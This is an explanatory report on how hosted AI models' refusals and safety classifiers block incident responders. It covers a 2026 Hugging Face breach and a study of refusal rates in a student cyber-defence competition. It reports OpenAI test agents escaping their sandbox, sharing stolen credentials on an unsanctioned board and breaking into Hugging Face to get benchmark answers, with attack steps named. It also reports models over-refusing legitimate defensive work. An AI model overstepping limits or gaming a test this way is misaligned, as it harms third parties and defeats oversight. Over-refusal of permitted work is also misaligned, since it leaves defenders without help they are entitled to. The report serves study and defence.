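# How AI refusals of cyberattack-related requests can hinder defenders during live incidents

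## What incident responders ask of AI models, and how those requests get blocked

Incident responders detect, investigate, contain and repair breaches of computer systems. They may belong to the organisation's own security team or to a hired firm. Many now use large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read logs and analyse malicious software. Most of the strongest models are hosted on the servers of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which decide what the models will do for customers. Both companies train their models to refuse to help with cyberattacks, and run separate filters that block requests that appear to seek such help.

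An incident responder's request often resembles an attacker's, because the responder is studying an attack. A refusal or filter that stops legitimate work is a false block. A false block delays any user, but during a breach, the intruder may still be inside the network while the responder looks for another way to get the answer.

### What a responder gives a model at each stage

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the definition of an incident in federal law, which covers anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information without lawful authority, as well as violations or imminent threats of violation of law or security policy. Ransomware and the theft of administrator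 passwords from a software supplier both count. Incidents used to be fairly rare and narrow, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

Monitoring software records large numbers of logins, network connections and program launches. Nearly all are harmless, and someone has to decide which unusual events amount to an incident. A responder who uses a model for this pastes in alerts and log excerpts and asks which entries belong together. The log includes the commands the intruder typed, such as those to list the administrator accounts, switch off the antivirus software and copy the password database.

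Investigation involves the most attack material. The responder has to work out the order of events, the machines involved in each, the weaknesses the intruder used and the root cause. The inputs include malware recovered from a disk, exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) captured on their way to a web server, and command-and-control traffic, the messages between compromised machines and the servers from which an attacker directs them. The responder asks what a program does when it starts, which address it contacts, how it decodes the reply, and whether an exploit worked against the organization's version of the software. Answering these questions can require the same work a malware author does, such as untangling deliberately scrambled code or fixing a sample that will not run in the laboratory.

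The responder must also look for the same traces on machines that nobody suspects yet. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on other targets.

Containment means stopping an attack from spreading by isolating servers, blocking addresses or disabling accounts. A responder might give the model a sample of command-and-control traffic and ask for a rule that blocks it. The responder might also ask where someone with a set of stolen credentials could go next from a particular server, which an intruder could ask in the same words. Some organisations deliberately delay containment, leaving the attacker running in a closed-off environment to gather evidence. The guide cautions that this can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access or compromise other systems. An unplanned delay, such as one caused by a model's refusal, carries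 the same risk.

During repair, the responder removes the intruder's foothold and restores normal operation by deleting malware, fixing security flaws, changing passwords and rebuilding machines from clean backups. Much of this looks like ordinary system administration, but some requests again involve attack material. For example, the responder may want a script that finds every copy of the mechanism restarting the malware, or may want to rerun the original exploit to check that the patch holds.

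### How one provider sorts these requests

A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve either defence or attack. In early July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of what it intended the filters on Claude Fable 5, then its newest general-release model, to block. It used four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Command and control, evading security software, writing or debugging malware, moving stolen data out | Block all |
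| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Log analysis, threat hunting, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow, apart from false positives |

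As written, the categories allow responders' work, but they describe activities, while a request arrives as text. Reverse engineering a piece of malware and debugging it both begin with pasting in the malware. A decoder for command-and-control traffic has to implement the attacker's protocol. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. For the high-risk group, it writes that legitimate and harmful cases are separated by context, namely who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

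In October 2026, Anthropic told users of its generally available models on its *Cyber Verification Program* page that they could triage security alerts and patch known issues, but that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis or exploit validation. The warning covers work done during the investigation stage, when responders have the most attack material to show a model.

### Three layers that can stop a request

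The model's own refusal is the innermost layer. A developer typically writes a policy on what the model should decline, then trains the model on examples that people or other models produced from that policy. The model applies what it learned to the whole conversation, including any files and anything the user says about their job. It cannot check whether what the user says about their job is true.

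Training of this kind has become more effective. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure measures resistance to misuse, not how often the model refuses responders' requests.

A safeguard classifier is a separate system that reads requests and answers during the conversation and blocks those it scores as harmful, regardless of what the model would have said. Anthropic builds its classifiers from specially prompted or fine-tuned versions of Claude and can run several at once, each to detect one type of harm. OpenAI also uses classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

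Some false blocks are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which classifiers block requests the company knows are likely benign and pass only those that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It then added a classifier that stopped a newly reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code but again chose a wide margin, citing the model's greater capabilities.

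Account-level limits work more slowly. Providers review patterns of use, and under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* the company may warn a customer or throttle, limit, suspend or end their access. The policy adds that a real-time block does not by itself indicate a violation, which may reassure a responder who has submitted several thousand malicious commands in one evening. OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions by the model itself. It warned that this monitor may wrongly stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks, and working through a large log is one such task. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

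Of these layers, only the account holds information about who is asking, such as an organisation's name, payment details, past behaviour and perhaps a verified identity document. The model and the classifier can use this information only if the provider passes it to them, and providers have begun to do so, both to tighten safeguards and to loosen them. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Verified-access schemes loosen the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

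In mid-2026, Anthropic explained in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it tied each approval to one organisation's ID, so an approved analyst who logged in through a personal workspace would still have requests blocked. A verified account establishes that a company does security work, but not whether a particular employee has authority over a particular server at the time of a request.

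### One command, two senders

Suppose a Windows server's log contains a command to create a scheduled task, followed by an "access denied" error. The task would have downloaded a script from the internet and run it every ten minutes. A responder pastes the command and the error into a model and asks what the command was for and why it failed. The intruder, who typed the command an hour earlier, makes the same request.

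The responder wants to know why the command failed because the reason is evidence of how far the intruder got. If Windows rejected the command because the account lacked administrator rights, the intruder had probably not yet taken over the server, and the responder knows to look for an attempt to gain those rights. An intruder who reads the same explanation learns which rights to get before trying again.

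A filter that has only the text of a request can recognise an attempt to keep a foothold and contact an outside server. It can also distinguish a request for an explanation from a request for a corrected command, which helps because responders seldom need the intruder's command repaired. But an explanation of why the command failed already contains most of the repair. The filter might also give weight to surrounding material, such as timestamped logs from a dozen machines, although an intruder with access to those machines can copy the logs too. The text does not show who owns the server, whether the sender has authority over it, or what the sender will do with the answer.

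Asking users to state their purpose does not solve this. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their opening passage. Both asked the model to use a set of cloud credentials to find files with names suggesting passwords or keys, download them, then clear the past day's audit logs. All three models refused one version and complied with the other. An attacker who learns which opening works can use it too.

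Linder and colleagues propose that providers rate the content of a request, rather than its stated intent, on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it helps defence, and how often legitimate users make such requests. This should make decisions more consistent, and it favours some typical responder work. For example, they rate analysing a network log for intrusion attempts as a significant defensive benefit. The approach cannot distinguish between the two people asking about the scheduled task, who would get the same decision by design. It also misses an attacker who splits an operation into pieces that each look minor, a weakness the paper acknowledges. One suggested extension is wider access for users who have verified their identity, which relies on information from outside the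 request.

### Why providers accept false blocks

An answer that helps a responder can also speed up an attack, and a provider cannot take it back once it is sent. Anthropic defends its prohibited category by arguing that those capabilities offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. Linder and colleagues also point out that a small fraction of attacks does a disproportionate share of the damage. A single answer to a capable attacker may therefore do more harm than a great many refusals to ordinary users. The stakes rise with the model's capabilities. OpenAI judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For such a model, leaning towards blocking is a reasonable default, but the case for it underestimates the harm of blocking legitimate work. Anthropic expected false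 positives to be frustrating for users, which is a fair description when the work is routine coding but too mild when it is an incident investigation.

### The asymmetry argument

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave the complaint its usual name, "the asymmetry problem". Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had suffered a break-in by models that OpenAI was evaluating, and the hosted models its staff first tried had blocked their analysis of the attack. Milner and Weinberger, in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have*, make the same case from the security company Echo. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

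1. Responders must submit attack material to get useful help.
2. The safeguard judges that material without knowing who submitted it.
3. Attackers have other tools, so the safeguard does little to slow them.
4. Responders have no adequate substitute in the time available.

If all four claims are true, the safeguard hinders the defence more than the attack during a breach. This conclusion depends on every one of them, and they are empirical claims whose truth can vary from one breach to another.

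Responders most clearly need to submit attack material when investigating an incident, because the attacker's commands are the evidence and a summary would omit the details they are asking about. They have less need to do so during repair, when they can often ask about a patch or a backup without including any malware.

In mid-2026, AI safeguards had little or no information about who an unverified customer was. They have more information about an organisation enrolled in a verified-access scheme, but they can still block its legitimate requests. A later version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page includes incident response and malware analysis in the program's basic tier, but still tells approved users to expect some refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work.

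The claim about attackers depends on how good their alternatives are, as well as whether they have any. Attackers can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download and run without a provider's filters, or work without AI. If these alternatives are much worse than hosted models, the safeguard slows attackers too, which is some benefit to weigh against the harm to responders. That benefit is small if the alternatives are nearly as good.

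Hugging Face had a substitute because it could run an open-weight model on its own machines. A small company without suitable hardware or anyone who has set up such a model could not readily do the same on the night of a breach. If it applied for verified access then, it would have to wait for a decision, which Anthropic aims to give within two days. The SANS Internet Storm Center, in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, advises teams that plan to rely on a commercial model to test it on real malicious files beforehand and to keep a local model in reserve. The fourth premise does not hold for teams that follow this advice, but they have to maintain a second system they may seldom use.

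## Hugging Face and OpenCode: hosted models refuse during live breaches

The asymmetry argument takes its name from a July 2026 breach in which AI agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's servers. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's staff reconstruct the attack, and the company hasn't said how much time they lost as a result. Its timeline does show a delay of almost two days that was unrelated to the refusals. Its security tools raised alerts over a weekend, and nobody connected them in time.

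### From a malicious dataset to the internal clusters

Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, whose servers then process the files so that visitors can preview them. On 11 July the agents exploited this service by publishing a dataset in HDF5, a format for large numerical files in which one file can point to data stored in another. Their dataset pointed to files on Hugging Face's server. The server checked web addresses against an approved list but did not check local file paths, so it opened its own files and returned the contents, including passwords and access tokens.

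This leaked secrets but did not let the agents run programs. They gained that ability later that day through Jinja2, a tool that fills in text templates and evaluates any expressions in them. The agents put Python code into a template in a dataset's configuration, and the server executed it. One agent noted the time as 17:24, in reasoning that appears in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

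Hugging Face runs its software on Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. The agents took credentials from each machine they controlled and used them to reach others. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a consultancy's summary of the company's findings, they had full control of one machine by 19:53 UTC and then built a self-restarting foothold across eleven machines. At 22:43 they used a stolen credential to gain administrator rights over several clusters, which was possible because its account had been given far too much access. The agents went from running code on a single worker to high-level control across multiple clusters in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

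They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and found them in five datasets. Hugging Face says these datasets were the only customer content they reached. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

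### When the attack began and when Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July gave few dates. Its longer account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gives the times. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes that account's summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

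The agents were inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure for roughly two and a half of those four and a half days, according to a Hugging Face passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They spent the first part of the period on other companies' machines, setting up a base from which to attack. Counting back from the last action puts their entry in the early hours of Saturday 11 July. They carried out 44% of all the logged actions that day.

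| Time (UTC unless noted) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | Earliest action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 9 July, 04:01 | Agents run commands as administrator on an outside machine, their base for the attack |
| 11 July, 17:24 (agent's own note, no time zone) | Agents run their own code on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator rights over several clusters |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after staff cut the agents' network access |
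| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own models to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the link |

The time of detection is known less exactly, but it was most likely before 14:14 on Monday 13 July, by which time staff had cut the agents off. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", after the agents had moved through its clusters over a weekend.

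Hugging Face credited AI with discovering the compromise. It uses a language model to triage security records, separating real signals from daily noise, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several monitoring tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody escalated the alerts as far as they deserved, so the signals were not connected while the agents were at work. The two accounts are compatible if the triage made the connection late. Hugging Face's repairs also suggest a delay, since it changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

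If the agent's 17:24 note was in UTC, the agents could run their own code on Hugging Face's servers for almost 45 hours before their last recorded action. The models refused after the breach was detected, when staff turned to the log, so the refusals cannot be why the agents had that much time.

### The work that hosted models refused

While forcing the agents out, staff retrieved part of the agents' logs from the outside machine the agents had used as a base. They could match these logs against Hugging Face's server records. The result was a list of more than 17,000 events, most of them failed attempts. Hugging Face judged it impractical to reconstruct the attack from this list by hand.

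The team needed to reconstruct the order of events from the log and extract indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses and file names that reveal the same intruder elsewhere. It also had to find out which credentials the agents had touched and separate the actions that had done real harm from the decoys.

The credentials were the hardest part, because the agents had disguised their traffic. They had no command server of their own and left commands and stolen data on public websites, including in Hugging Face datasets, after compressing the material, scrambling it with a key and splitting it into pieces. According to noze, the investigators recovered four times as many stolen secrets after reproducing the key as a plain search of the logs had found. Relying on the plain search would have left most of the stolen secrets off the list of those to cancel.

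Hugging Face first gave this work to hosted models. It had to submit "large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads, and C2 [command and control] artifacts", and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the blocked tasks as malware analysis and incident-response analysis.

The 16 July disclosure did not identify the providers, and Fortune (2026) reported only that the team had tried an unnamed model from a leading American company. The 27 July timeline named one provider. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that, in Hugging Face's words, they "refused a large part of that work". noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* give the same two names. Hugging Face originally used the plural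 "providers", so a second company's models may also have blocked requests, but these accounts name only Anthropic's.

"A large part" is also milder than Hugging Face's original disclosure, in which the company wrote simply that using hosted models "did not work". Presumably Claude answered some requests, but too few for Hugging Face to run the investigation with it.

Refusing much of this work was a mistake by Anthropic's own standard, since its list for Fable 5 classed log analysis and malware reverse engineering as benign. Decoding the agents' command-and-control messages was a less clear case. In noze's paraphrase, Hugging Face complained that the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

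It is unclear whether the models declined the requests or a safeguard classifier stopped them. Hugging Face used both "refused" and "blocked". The remedy would depend on which happened. A provider can exempt a customer from a classifier without retraining the model, but the model may still refuse if it learned to do so in training. Anthropic passes blocked Fable requests to a weaker Opus model, but this probably would not have helped the investigation, since Hugging Face also tried Opus.

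### What the team did instead

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used a quantised version, which stores the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. The investigators used it to work out the scrambling scheme, decode most of the hidden payloads and build an interface for tracing the agents' actions. According to Hugging Face's own account, the triage system had already flagged the compromise before the team used GLM-5.2 to analyse the log. Several news reports overstated the model's role. Fortune, for instance, reported that the company had used it to detect the attack.

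Hugging Face reported that the analysis took hours, where such work would usually take days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems.

Hugging Face's claim about speed was based on comparing AI-assisted analysis with the usual method. The time saved is a reason to use some capable model, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 was faster or better than Claude would have been without the blocks. Nobody has published a comparison of the two models on this log.

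A local model also helps keep incident data confidential, a benefit that has little to do with refusals. A team that pastes an intruder's logs into a hosted model may be sending live passwords to another company, even if the provider blocks nothing. Some organisations would choose a local model for that reason alone, and better access to hosted models would not address their concern.

### How much the refusals cost

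The refusals delayed Hugging Face's analysis by roughly three days at most. Hugging Face published its main findings on 16 July, three days after it shut the agents out, and the attempts with hosted models, the switch to GLM-5.2 and the analysis all had to fit into that period or begin shortly before it. The delay may well have been under a day, since the analysis took only hours once it was running and Hugging Face's business is hosting open models.

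The agents may already have been gone when the models refused. The staff obtained the agents' logs only while they were stopping the intrusion, and the full log runs to 14:14 on 13 July, so they could not have had all of it before then. The staff may have started on an earlier portion, so some refusals may have come while the agents still had access. But the published sequence of events does not show that the refusals kept the agents in the network any longer.

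Delay can still do harm after an intruder has lost access, because a stolen password works until somebody cancels it. On 20 July, while investigating its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, but a slower investigation might have left those two usable for longer. Hugging Face had also begun replacing secrets more widely as a precaution, and a company that replaces everything depends less on knowing exactly what the intruder took. In its disclosure, Hugging Face does not attribute any further theft or damage to the refusals.

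This account comes mainly from Hugging Face, the victim. noze noted in its summary that independent forensic confirmation was still missing. OpenAI has since confirmed the intrusion from its side in a technical report, whose key findings the security company CrowdStrike helped validate. OpenAI also confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models when the two companies' teams connected. This supports Hugging Face's account of using a substitute model, but doesn't confirm its account of what Claude refused.

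Other users have met similar refusals, which makes Hugging Face's account more plausible. AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that models from two providers, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, refused security requests from his team. In one case, Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for security problems. This does not appear to have been an emergency, but scanning software for flaws is more routine than decoding an intruder's traffic.

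### OpenAI's models were the attacker

On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were OpenAI's. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' maximum capability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that its customers' requests pass through.

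The test environment was supposed to have no internet access except through Artifactory, a program that fetched software packages for the agents. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get out. They had also used Artifactory as a message board, where agents in separate runs of the test exchanged notes, stolen credentials and working exploits. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions and tried to get them.

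OpenAI took several days to realise this. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led it to look into the ExploitGym tests, and the next day the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face recognised some of the credentials OpenAI had found as stolen. It had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the agents' outside storage account in its own investigation.

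The SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers in July to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until somebody corroborated it. That was sensible at the time, but the evidence is now much stronger. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also describes OpenAI agents coordinating a hack of Hugging Face over several days on an unsanctioned message board.

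The disclosure weakens one premise of the asymmetry argument, that attackers have other tools and so safeguards do little to slow them. Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Either would have shown that an outsider could get this level of help despite the safeguards. But the attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role, and both ran without the protections applied to customers. An ordinary criminal could not have rented that system. OpenAI argues in its technical report that its production safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If that is right, the breach is evidence that safeguards on hosted models can be useful against attackers.

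This may not hold for long, since OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. But the July breach cannot show that attackers already had such capabilities.

The defenders would have met the same refusals if the intruder had been a criminal group or a teenager. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) notes that the type of safeguard OpenAI had loosened for the attack later obstructed the clean-up. That is accurate, but OpenAI and Anthropic made separate decisions. OpenAI removed protections from its models during a test that it failed to contain, while Anthropic kept its protections in place for a customer it could not tell apart from an attacker. Better containment at OpenAI would have prevented this breach, but it would not help the next company that pastes an intruder's commands into Claude.

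### How Hugging Face and OpenAI responded

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a tested local model ready before an incident. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers concerned.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it was bringing Hugging Face into Trusted Access for Cyber, its verified-access scheme, and encouraged other defenders to apply. This was eight days after the agents' last action, so the access could help Hugging Face improve its defences but came too late for the original log analysis. OpenAI's scheme also could not lift blocks on Claude, so a company that wants several hosted models available during a breach needs an arrangement with each provider.

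### OpenCode

A provider reportedly responded faster in October 2026, when OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, was breached. Models reportedly helped its team for a while and then refused, until OpenAI granted fuller access during the incident. This account deserves much less weight than the Hugging Face case, for which both the victim and the attacker's developer have published detailed timelines. If this account is accurate, it shows that a provider can loosen its safeguards quickly enough to help a team during a breach. It also suggests that testing a model beforehand on a few malicious files may not be enough, because a model that accepts early requests in an investigation may still refuse later ones.

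## A student defence competition: how often models refused 2,390 legitimate requests

Two breaches are too few to show how often models refuse defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations between language models and students defending a practice network at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an annual US contest. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which the paper counts as legitimate defensive work. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers.

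### The competition and the count

Student teams defend live systems while professional attackers try to break in. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes the April 2026 final, in which ten teams of eight students faced security veterans. A team lost points whenever the attackers got into its machines and stole data, and the attackers wrote malware the students had never seen. Two of the attackers, Dan Borges and Alex Levinson, also co-wrote the refusal study.

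The study appeared in March 2026, so its conversations come from a competition held before then. Researchers usually measure refusals with requests they write themselves, but these came from students under attack, which brings the data closer to a real breach. The students had less experience than most professional responders, though, and may have worded their requests differently.

Each conversation had one request and one answer. Each answer came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I'm unable to" or "against my guidelines" and counted any match as a refusal.

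Similar word lists sorted the requests. One list contained eleven attack terms, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Another identified claims of authorisation through terms such as "authorized" or "blue team", the usual name for the defenders in a security exercise. A third assigned each request to one of eight task types.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
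| Answered by GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Answered by Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| With an attack term | 30.5% |
| Without an attack term | 11.2% |
| Claiming authorisation | 21.8% |
| Not claiming authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (tightening settings against attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude refused about three times as often as Llama. The paper does not explain how the conversations were divided among the models, so some of that gap could come from differences in what the students asked.

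The task figures need more caution because the paper doesn't give the number of requests for each type. Seven refusals out of sixteen would produce the 43.8% for system hardening. That figure also fits poorly with the authors' view that models refuse most when a task involves attack material. The program assigned each request to the first type it matched, and it checked for malware, vulnerabilities and incidents before hardening, so the hardening group contains no request that mentions malware, an exploit or a breach.

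### Attack vocabulary explains few of the refusals

The models refused requests containing an attack term 2.72 times as often as the rest. The rest were all the other requests in the data, not the same questions in milder words, though Campbell and colleagues call them "semantically equivalent". Students who write "payload" are often asking for something different from those who don't.

The attack terms were also rare. Judging by the published percentages, about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained at least one, and the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so of the 291 refusals, nearly nine in ten, were of requests with none of the eleven terms, so avoiding those terms would have prevented few refusals.

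A prediction test in the study supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused, and scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the presence of attack terms or claims of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, scored 0.827.

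Refused requests also tended to resemble one another. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to treat a region of meaning as close to harm, and that defenders' questions fall inside it. This explanation fits the results better than a list of forbidden words would. It does not show that the models ignored intent, since embeddings also capture it. Campbell and colleagues leave open what the boundary of that region represents.

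### Claiming to be authorised

Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of requests without that claim. The refusal rate was highest, at 50%, when a request combined the claim with an attack term, but the percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests, of which the models refused five.

The paper offers two explanations. Saying "I'm authorised" may signal to the model that the request is sensitive and deserves more scrutiny. Or the model may have learned that people attempting jailbreaks often claim to be security researchers, and so treats the claim as a warning sign.

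A simpler possibility is that people mention permission when their request looks harmful, but not when they want something routine, such as renaming a file. The nature of the request would then lead to both the claim of permission and the refusal.

To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite requests to remove the claim while keeping the technical content. Among the roughly 120 requests in the group, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or about ten fewer refusals.

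This is some evidence that the claim itself does harm, but the test lacked a control. The paper describes rewriting requests the models had refused, and a model may answer on a second attempt even with the same wording. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a study of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, found that refusals were inconsistent between runs. Resending the students' original requests unchanged would have shown how much of the fall came from chance.

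In the only example the paper prints, a student asked for a "sprayer", a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, for a "competition try-out". Llama refused. The rewritten request dropped the try-out and the aim of training "our cyber athletes", but still mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge", and Llama helped. Because the rewrite changed several things at once, the example doesn't show which change mattered. The student also wanted an attack tool for training, which is perhaps legitimate but a poor example of defending a live system.

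Even if the effect is smaller than it looks, the study gives defenders no reason to expect that stating their role will help. Linder and colleagues propose judging requests by content, which would mean ignoring such statements. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a post about the study, recommends having the system around the model signal authorisation instead of relying on words in a prompt.

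Campbell also reports that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way. This increase disappeared when the request also contained attack terms or a claim of authorisation. The increase could be the study's most useful result for responders, but neither the post nor the paper gives a figure for it.

### Errors in the count

The program that detected refusals made many mistakes. Three authors labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with the program on 80% of them. It had flagged half of these answers as refusals, while they counted 35%, so they infer that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

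That inference may be wrong for the overall rate. The program flagged only 12.2% of the full set but half of the sample, so the sample cannot have been an ordinary random draw. Suppose it contained 100 flagged answers and 100 unflagged ones. The agreement figures would then mean that about 35 of the flagged answers were not refusals and about five of the unflagged ones were. Unflagged answers are seven times as common in the full data, so the errors would nearly cancel out and leave the overall rate close to 12%. The extreme figures would change more. If the errors were spread evenly across task types, the rate for system hardening would fall to about 31% and the rate for log analysis would rise from zero to about 5%.

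The program probably made more errors on some topics than on others. One of the phrases it treated as a warning about misuse was "could be used for". A helpful answer about malware or insecure settings might easily explain that an open port could be used for moving between machines, and the program would have counted that answer as a refusal.

It is also unclear whether the 12.2% includes vague answers. The paper says it combined outright refusals with "degraded assistance", meaning generic advice that avoids useful detail. Campbell's post describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says the problem rate rises when degraded answers are included. The program's published phrases are more consistent with the post, since none of them would detect a polite answer that lacks useful detail.

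### What the refusals cost the students

Each conversation stopped after one answer, so the data do not show whether a student reworded a refused request and got help a minute later. This gap is important because a refusal that delays a student by a minute matters much less than one that ends the attempt.

The competition offered an unusually good way to measure how much refusals hurt defenders, because every team received a score. Campbell and colleagues write that they computed the correlation between teams' refusal rates and their scores, but they report no result in the main text or the appendix. Their warnings about slower response and weaker defence are plausible, but they have published no evidence that teams with more refusals did worse.

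The study also included no malicious requests, so it cannot show what the refusals prevented. A model that answered everything would have scored perfectly. Judging whether a 19.5% refusal rate was too high would require knowing how often the same model refuses requests from attackers.

The paper predicts that refusals will do more damage when AI agents defend a network on their own, because an agent may fail silently where a person would try again. At the April 2026 final, Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 AI agents that worked with little human help and finished seventh of eleven. Refusals evidently did not stop the agents from mounting a defence, though Anthropic may have given its own entry looser safeguards. According to The Star, two of the professional attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to organise and carry out their attacks. These attackers may also have had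 special access, but they did not have to go without a hosted model.

### Why log analysis drew no refusals here

Log analysis was the only task that the students' models never refused, yet Hugging Face was blocked when it tried to analyse an attack log. Much of this discrepancy comes from how the study sorted its requests. Log analysis was last on the list of task types, so a request was placed there only if it matched no earlier type. "Search this log for signs that the server was compromised" would count as incident response because of the word "compromised". A log that contained the word "exploit" would count as vulnerability assessment. The log analysis category therefore held only log work that did not mention malware, exploits, breaches, passwords, firewalls or port scans.

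Depending on how Hugging Face worded its request, the study would have moved it from that group to either incident response, where models refused 18.9% of requests, or malware analysis, where they refused 34.3%.

Two other differences probably mattered, although neither source tested them. Hugging Face submitted a lot of live attack material, whereas a student's question about a log may have included only a few harmless lines. Hugging Face also used 2026 models that ran behind separate safeguard classifiers, while the student data come from the models' written answers and so mostly cover the models' own refusals.

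### Measurements on current models

The study tested three models from 2024, so its refusal rates are out of date. Newer figures exist, but each measures something different, and none comes from repeating the students' requests.

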